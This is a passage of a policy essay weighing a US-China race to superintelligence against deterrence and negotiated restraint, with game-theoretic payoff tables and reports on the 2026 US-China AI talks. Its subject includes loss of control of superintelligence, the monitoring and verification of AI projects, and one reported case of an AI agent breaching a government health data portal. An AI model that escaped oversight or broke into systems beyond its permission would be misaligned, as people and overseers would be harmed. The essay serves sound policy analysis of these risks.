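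The threshold for an attack is less definite, because a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. The clearest trigger is fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion and which Aschenbrenner expects to cause an intelligence explosion. A rival would want to stop this research because it might give the project's owner control over everyone else, or release an AI that nobody could control. The second danger might lead even a Chinese government that fully trusted American intentions to sabotage an American project.

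To stop sabotage from turning into war, states would tell each other in advance which projects they would respond to, and how. They would build data centres far from cities and prepare better cyberattacks so they would not need missiles. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI, perhaps with the help of AI inspectors that reported only whether a site was breaking the rules. The stalemate is supposed to be temporary. Once relations had improved, states could develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and an agreement to share the benefits.

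Hendrycks and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to a project like Aschenbrenner's. They argue that satellites could easily see a huge government compound in the desert, and that China would not wait for the project to succeed. The stronger the case that superintelligence would be decisive, the more reason rivals have to stop the project. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this contradiction "the Manhattan Trap".

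*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but raises several objections. Sabotage could escalate into a military conflict, and would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, raises further problems. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, distinguishes between threatening a state that has violated clear safety standards and attacking one when no such standards exist. The threshold in MAIM is closer to the second case. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian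 AI often look identical, so a government could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Karl Mueller notes that it can be hard to tell who carried out a cyberattack or an act of sabotage, which weakens any threat to retaliate. Secrecy also makes sabotage less effective as a warning. Hendrycks and his co-authors count it as an advantage that training runs often go wrong by themselves, but a developer who blames a sabotaged run on bad luck will just try again.

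*Superintelligence Strategy* answers some of these objections. It denies recommending attacks and says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, just as the analysts who described mutual assured destruction were not calling for nuclear war. That is a fair answer to the charge of warmongering, but it does not make escalation less likely. The paper accepts that sabotage would only buy time, since delay is all that sabotage is meant to achieve. Its answer to the problem of well-protected projects is the agreement not to fortify data centres. But it also says that MAIM works without lengthy treaty negotiations, and rivals that could negotiate and verify such an agreement might be able to limit the dangerous projects directly.

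### Whether superintelligence would win wars

The danger of a first strike depends on the belief that a lead in AI would be decisive. Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War. He thinks guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights decided it.

However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it could not threaten American cities after its army had collapsed. The coalition also had a limited aim. It drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, and he stayed there for another twelve years. The United States had an even greater technological advantage over the Taliban, but it left Afghanistan after twenty years and the Taliban took over again. In most wars, a country uses only part of its strength because it has a limited interest in the outcome, and better weapons don't make its voters care more. If AI replaced soldiers with machines, voters might tolerate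 a war for longer because few of their own people would be dying, but wars would also be easier to start.

In his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not overcome a well-prepared nuclear deterrent. Nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome such a deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy all of the weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence against them.

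Fearon gives several reasons to doubt that AI could do either:

- A successful first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand.
- The defender can respond cheaply with decoys, random movements and communications that are cut off from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.
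- Missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. A country that feared a perfect missile shield could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into its enemy's cities. Concerns about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances.

Aschenbrenner can reply that these are today's obstacles, and that a billion superintelligent scientists would find ways around them. Fearon thinks serious policy discussion becomes impossible if people can assume AI will be able to do anything the laws of physics allow. He makes an exception for something close to mind control, which could defeat a deterrent by influencing the people who operate it. Fearon also points out that factories, training and military organisations would delay any new weapon. Jeffrey Ding similarly expects AI to spread slowly through armies.

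But countermeasures also take time, and a country cannot build a new fleet of submarines in the few months that Aschenbrenner thinks might separate human-level AI from superintelligence. China is also in a weaker position than Russia, because it has far fewer warheads and fewer missile submarines. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest if the leader's new weapons take years to build. If the leader instead used software, for example to attack the system that controls the defender's missiles, the defender might have less time, although it could reduce the danger now by isolating that system better.

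Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is more dismissive and sees almost no chance of a single system that exceeds human beings in every area, even by 2041. His argument about war doesn't depend on that forecast. He says war will still be a costly form of bargaining between people who are willing to kill and die, and that machines cannot supply the judgement about what is worth fighting for. He fears governments will overestimate their AI and stumble into long, bloody wars that the AI fails to win.

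If Fearon is right, there is less reason to strike first. There is also less to gain from winning the race, because an authoritarian state that led in AI could not simply conquer the United States or France. Suppose that an authoritarian lead were worth 60 to each member instead of 10 in the invented figures used to compare racing with restraint. Racing would then be better for members only if the risk of catastrophe were below about 21 per cent, down from 37. For everyone, the limit would fall from 22 per cent to about 19. Not every country would be protected from conquest. Fearon thinks that better AI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that countries without nuclear weapons could lose territory to whoever used AI best.

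The danger of pre-emption shrinks only if political leaders agree with Fearon. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Leaders in Beijing could start a war because they wrongly thought they were about to lose their deterrent. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. American claims that superintelligence will be decisive make such fears more likely, even if the claims are false.

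### Famine far from the fighting

A nuclear war between the leading powers would probably kill more people outside those countries than inside them. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) uses models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many calories each country would have once stored food ran out. It covers six wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia. In these wars, burning cities would send between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight.

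A nuclear war that put more than 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere would cause mass food shortages in almost every country. Fish and livestock could not make up for the lost crops, and wasting less food would help only a little. Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, which is more than the two countries' combined population, and that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion. The United States and Russia together have fewer than 500 million inhabitants, so at least nine in ten of the deaths from their war would be in other countries.

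Scientists disagree about how much soot there would be. The review *Extinction of the human species* contrasts these results with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and less severe effects. Congress asked the National Academies to examine the evidence, and their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), finds major uncertainties at every stage. The uncertainties are largest about how cities would burn and how people would respond, and they accumulate from one stage to the next. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies want researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. The report leaves out radioactive fallout, so it does not cover all the harm.

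The famine estimates also depend on what people would do afterwards. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, which is plausible in a panic but not certain. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines how people might survive on foods that can be produced with much less sunlight. It treats the case with 150 million tonnes of soot as one of many possibilities. Such foods could save many lives, but rich countries would probably find it easier than Niger or Bangladesh to produce them quickly.

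The figure of 5 billion is not a forecast for a war over AI, because none of the six wars is between the United States and China. A war between them might produce less soot than the worst case, since China has far fewer warheads than Russia, but the amount would depend on how many cities burned.

Even a much lower figure would matter to an impartial judge. If racing added one percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people, the expected death toll would rise by 50 million. A planner who counted only Americans would count at most about 3.4 million of those deaths, because the United States has roughly 340 million inhabitants. If the famine killed a tenth as many people, the expected toll would still rise by 5 million, and many of those deaths would be in countries that had no part in the race.

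Outsiders could also suffer from a smaller conflict. Attacks on power plants near data centres would also cut off electricity to homes and hospitals. American companies' data centres in the Gulf might be especially tempting targets, since an attacker could hope that the United States would respond less violently than it would to an attack on Texas. The MAIM proposal to build data centres far from cities would reduce this danger, but it would not protect people who work at the sites or depend on the same power supply.

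### Whether weakness would be safer

Democracies would not necessarily prevent war by falling behind. Aschenbrenner thinks a close race would be more dangerous than a large American lead, because new weapons would repeatedly upset the military balance and each side would fear what the other was about to deploy. A country that is weak enough also invites attack. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 because it expected an easy victory. American restraint meant to avoid war could instead cause one if it left China with a lead in AI that made invading Taiwan look easy.

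Some writers think the length of the race matters more than who is ahead. In her chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows how capable the other's AI is, so she thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage disagrees because he expects speed to make companies and governments careless. Openness also does not always reassure a rival. If it showed Beijing that the United States was about to win decisively, Beijing would be more tempted to strike.

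In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than concentrate on winning the race or try to slow it down. Much of this advice would also suit outsiders, since a country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first, and its rival has less reason to attack it.

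An impartial judge can therefore support a strong defence without supporting every kind of military superiority. Mobile missile launchers in the western Pacific would make it harder to invade Taiwan, but they need not threaten China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's swarms of tiny drones would threaten that ability. Amodei doesn't specify in his 2024 essay whether "robust military superiority" includes weapons like these drones, and Chinese military planners will probably assume that it does.

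## Whether there is a workable alternative to racing

Someone can accept that racing is dangerous and still support it because every alternative looks worse. The main alternative is negotiated restraint, a verifiable agreement among rival states to slow or limit the most dangerous AI development. The agreement would have to include China and hold even though each side would be tempted to cheat.

### The case against treaties

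In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that being a few months behind could mean being behind forever. Washington and Beijing would therefore recognise the danger and the potential gains from cheating at the same time. A state could achieve what he calls "breakout" by starting a crash programme in secret and winning before anyone responded. He adds that climate treaties have had poor results on what he considers a much easier problem.

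Aschenbrenner thinks arms control can work when cheating gains little. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals substantially, but each kept thousands of weapons. If one had secretly built a few hundred more, the other could still have destroyed it. In a world without nuclear weapons, however, the first state to build ten could threaten all the others. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way. He also thinks arms control fails when technology is changing quickly, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

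The naval treaty is a mixed precedent. It limited the leading naval powers' battleships, but they then competed in cruisers, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. Still, the battleship limits lasted more than a decade, much longer than the two-year lead Aschenbrenner hopes for.

Two agreements from 1972 also support different conclusions. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers gave up nationwide missile defences, which might have let one of them attack without fear of retaliation. Each side monitored the other by satellite, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But missile defences worked badly at the time, so neither side gave up much. The Biological Weapons Convention supports Aschenbrenner's view. It had no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with an enormous weapons programme.

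How easily a state could break out of an agreement depends on where the agreement stops development. A state has little reason to cheat if others can notice and respond before it gains a decisive advantage. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on this reasoning. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. A pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period Aschenbrenner mainly has in mind, would leave other states very little time to respond. A limit that took effect before AI could do most AI research would leave them more.

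That is a reason to negotiate early, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to wait until the United States is clearly winning. His model is nuclear non-proliferation. But in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. By the time of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and the two rivals negotiated much of the text together. A China that had clearly lost might accept terms like those Stalin refused, but the nuclear precedent gives little support for waiting.

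### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of the case for racing and argue that racing is a mistake even so. They write about the security of states, mostly the United States, rather than everyone's welfare. They take two assumptions from supporters of the race:

- Superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in capability, since a gradual improvement would let rivals keep up or intervene, and it requires the power to defeat a nuclear deterrent.
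- States are reasonably rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. A state that did not understand would have no reason to race.

If both are true, they argue, a state that wanted to win would have to get past three dangers.

The first danger is war, because a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways an American project could avoid this. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might try to hide the project, but it could hardly hide the data centres, the electricity use and the movements of researchers. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that it didn't need to attack, but then the race would be too close for safety pauses. Chinese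 spies could also shrink the American lead by stealing the research, and keeping them out would give China more reason to attack.

The next danger is loss of control. The paper gives no probability for this, but argues that it must be more likely if superintelligence is decisive. To be decisive, an AI would have to outperform every rival's AI, so it would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to adapt their methods of control. Losing control would also be worst with such an AI, because it could defeat every army.

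The last danger is that the few people controlling such a system could dominate their own country as well as its enemies. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could therefore end American democracy, particularly after a secret race.

This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner, who holds both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who wants a large advantage for democracies but doesn't expect it to be decisive. On that view, China has less reason to attack, AI may improve slowly enough for people to keep control, and a lead is still worth having. The paper accepts that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Anthropic's plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months probably falls between the two.

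### Two ways to model the choice

Katzke and Futerman argue that the three dangers make an AI race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will too. Many people instead think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The first table uses Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first in each cell.

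| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second table turns this into a prisoner's dilemma by changing one number, the payoff to a state that races alone.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

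In the trust dilemma, if China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for the United States whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 10 if both held back.

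The trust dilemma also doesn't require complete trust. Let p be the probability, in American eyes, that China will hold back. Holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if

10p > 1 + p

which is true when p is above about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification can be far from perfect. But the figure is low because they chose a low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 8, the United States would need to be at least 33 per cent confident. At 12, no amount of confidence would be enough. The paper gives reasons for thinking that winning would be dangerous, but it can't show that the payoff is nearer 2 than 12.

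### Governments that would rather win

The payoffs also depend on whose welfare is counted. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A state that cares only about its own survival regards those two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead because 10 per cent is the smaller risk, even though it is risking human extinction.

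Most people in the world would not regard the two outcomes as equally bad. In the invented figures, outsiders value a democratic lead at 70 and an authoritarian one at 50. Suppose that they also value a world in which nobody builds superintelligence at 70, and that China would be as likely as the United States to keep control. If the United States goes ahead, outsiders can expect 0.9 × 70, or 63. If it holds back, they can expect 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 50, or 65, so they would narrowly prefer it to hold back. Members, who have much more to fear from China, would still want to go ahead.

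A government could prefer to win the race even when its citizens would prefer restraint. Its leaders would control an extremely powerful technology, while most citizens would get only a share of the benefits and face all of the danger. Racing alone might then be worth 12 to the leaders and 2 to everybody else. This is a serious problem for the paper's conclusion because leaders, rather than citizens, negotiate treaties. The problem applies to China, where citizens can't vote their leaders out, and to some extent to the United States.

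Leaders may also not believe in the dangers. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", though he also said that it needs careful watching. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general.) Frudd (2026), in the Epoch Times report *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes this will act as if in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true payoffs are those of a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman accept that restraint depends on political leaders understanding the danger, and regard lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than lack of technology. In a democracy, voters and legislators can help build that will. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development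 and a ban on superintelligence.

### Checking compliance

Trust would be easier if each side could see what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also show an enemy where to strike. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements are easier if the military technology looks different from civilian technology, and if armies and economies don't already depend on the technology.

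AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because superintelligence does not yet exist, so no economy relies on it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that report how people use them could add to what satellites show. A government could also keep its military AI on separate sites, so that inspectors would not learn about it.

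A workable alternative to racing seemed more plausible in 2024 than it does now. AI companies use their largest data centres both to serve customers and to develop the next model. Satellite images can show the buildings and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated AI researchers. A company could therefore come close to superintelligence while appearing to run an ordinary, very profitable business.

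In a 2025 RAND paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check compliance with AI agreements in six largely independent ways. Some use security features built into AI chips, others use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the rest rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that wanted to cheat would have to get past several of them. But many of these devices have yet to be built or tested against a determined government, so a treaty signed today would have to rely heavily on satellites, informants and inspectors.

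The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence could easily kill everyone, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that shows how far monitoring might have to go. Under it, states would limit the size of training runs, forbid some kinds of research, and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Two ordinary servers can hold 16 H100s, so inspectors would need access to universities and medium-sized companies as well as the few giant sites that Katzke and Futerman discuss.

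The limits have to be strict because AI becomes cheaper to train. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, the rate Amodei estimates, a developer could get the same result after five years with about a thousandth of the computing power. An agreement that limited chips but not research would therefore become easier to break every year, and research is harder to monitor than data centres.

A pause of a year or two in the largest projects looks verifiable with methods that mostly exist already, especially if both governments cooperate. Tegmark is prepared to wait decades, but a pause that long would require far more intrusive monitoring, which would also give governments a powerful means of surveillance. Both members and outsiders would have reason to worry about who controlled it.

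### Whether China is racing

An agreement also requires less sacrifice if the other side was not planning to race. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", but did not claim that China had started a national effort to build superintelligence.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance and global risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race to superintelligence has gone well beyond the evidence that China's government is racing. He fears that this talk could help start such a race.

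China's published plans mostly support him. The 2017 national AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it concentrated on industry and research in general. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about using AI in science, manufacturing, public services and government. Its adoption targets for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents are more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and it sets no date for superintelligence. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told Trump in November 2026 that AI should always remain under human control.

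There is also evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. China is also trying to stop relying on American chips. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they are building their own supply, though he thinks they are many years behind. Finally, a secret programme would not appear in China's published plans.

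Some Chinese companies appear to be trying to build superintelligence, while the government seems more interested in using AI widely and not depending on the United States. Much the same is true in America, where private companies are racing. If Beijing has no crash programme to build superintelligence, it would give up less by agreeing not to start one. An American national project might provoke it into starting one. But a government that isn't racing may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

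### What a failed attempt would cost

The invented example can show how confident the United States should be before it tries negotiated restraint. The earlier figures for restraint included the possibility of failure, but here they apply only to an agreement that holds. Such an agreement is worth 56.1 when everyone counts equally, compared with 53.6 for racing with a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe.

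Now suppose that the United States slows down, the agreement collapses, and the race starts again with China much closer. The risk of catastrophe rises to 35 per cent and the chance of a democratic lead falls to 70 per cent, so the failed attempt is worth 42.5. If the agreement holds with probability h, it is worth attempting when

56.1h + 42.5(1 − h) > 53.6

or when h is above about 82 per cent. Few people would be that confident of any agreement with China. The table shows how the answer changes if failure costs less.

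| What failure costs | Risk of catastrophe after failure | Chance of a democratic lead after failure | Value of failure | Agreement must hold with a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the lead | 35% | 70% | 42.5 | 82% |
| A little of the lead | 28% | 85% | 50.3 | 57% |
| None of the lead | 25% | 90% | 53.6 | Anything above zero |

If the United States can seek an agreement with China to slow down without losing any of its lead, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, because failure would leave the world where it would have been anyway. The United States could therefore keep its lead while it negotiated and tested ways of checking compliance, and slow down only when it had good reason to think China would too. This would not work if China refused to negotiate seriously until the United States had already given something up.

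Members and outsiders would again disagree. If a failed attempt would lose most of the lead, outsiders would want to try for an agreement once its chance of success passed about 66 per cent. Members would not want to try even if success were certain, since racing is worth 68 to them and restraint only 57.6. If racing carried only a 15 per cent risk, it would be better for the world as a whole than an agreement that held.

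### Talks and competition in 2026

The events of 2026 are some evidence that democracies can hold talks with China while keeping a lead in AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Until then, little had followed from Xi and President Biden's 2024 promise to keep humans in control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons.

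Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's later state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue begins"), from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, gives 27 November as the date of the next round.

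Meanwhile, the United States kept trying to stay ahead. On 16 November it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, and the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the meeting as warm. The next day, Frudd reports, Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". He saw no conflict between this and cooperating with China on military AI.

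Talks might even help the leading side. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials say talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China presumably learns something about the United States too.

But the two governments have agreed to very little that would slow either down. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in all military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The governments would also have to define a "major" action and decide how much a human must do. A general who approved an AI's plans without reading them might still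 comply with the agreement. And it wouldn't prevent either country from building superintelligence, as long as a person gave the final military order.

The incident channel could be more useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, for example when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick explanation could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack, and so protect people far beyond the two countries. Other countries would not be included in the channel, even if they were the victims. Australia, for example, has said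 that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. That would make it hard to agree on limits now. But a much larger American lead might not help, since the United States would then have less reason to accept limits.

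Common standards for testing look like the most promising next step. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods of evaluating advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both required the same tests, neither would lose much of its position relative to the other. But tests before release would not cover models that a company uses only internally, and an intelligence explosion could begin with those.

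Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" could help with that problem. According to the news agency ANI, the essay proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. A letter from AI employees, "Pacing the Frontier", took up the same theme. Evaluators who worked inside a company could see models before release and learn what it was using its chips for. They would not answer to any foreign government, but inspectors who did could later use their methods. Amodei still wants democracies to keep their lead, so his plan is closer to negotiating while ahead than to giving up the race.

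American officials have also begun to offer some of the reassurance that Aschenbrenner would leave until the end. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States was seeking the "strangulation of China" or a change of regime, though he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Chinese leaders have reason to be sceptical two weeks after new chip restrictions, but an early promise is still easier to believe than a late one. Colby's denial that the United States seeks regime change is also at odds with Amodei's original hope that the entente would promote democracy in China.

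### A jointly governed project

In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose that states build advanced AI together, through a single, highly secure international organisation that alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced systems. If China and the United States both joined, neither would need to fear the other winning. But everyone else would have to stop, so the project would need much the same verification as a treaty. It would also leave the world with a single source of the most powerful AI, with no rival to expose its mistakes or abuses.

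Forethought has examined a looser model, Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its partners built a global satellite network. When it began in 1964, the United States held a 61 per cent share, which gave it effective control. Under permanent rules that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Many poorer countries joined and got a service they could not have built themselves. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival network.

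An AI project on these lines could start with the United States and its allies and admit others later. The coalition's promises to outsiders would be more believable, because outsiders would have votes and a right to the service. It would also be harder for an American president to cut them off, provided some of the data centres were outside the United States. But as long as China stayed out, there would still be a race, with most of the same danger of war and pressure to cut corners.

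In the invented example, suppose that a jointly governed project made a democratic lead worth 80 to each outsider instead of 70, while the risk of catastrophe stayed at 25 per cent. Racing would then be worth 59.3 to the world, compared with 56.1 for restraint that holds. If shared decisions and leaked secrets also cut the chance of a democratic lead from 90 to 80 per cent, racing would be worth 56.4, about the same as restraint. Better terms for outsiders could therefore matter as much as a large difference in the chance of winning.

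An AI project modeled on Intelsat would need different voting rules to give outsiders much say. Intelsat members' votes depended largely on how much they used the network, so rich countries had most of the votes. Under the same rule, Ethiopia would have very little say in an AI project, even though its people would face the same risk of catastrophe as everyone else.
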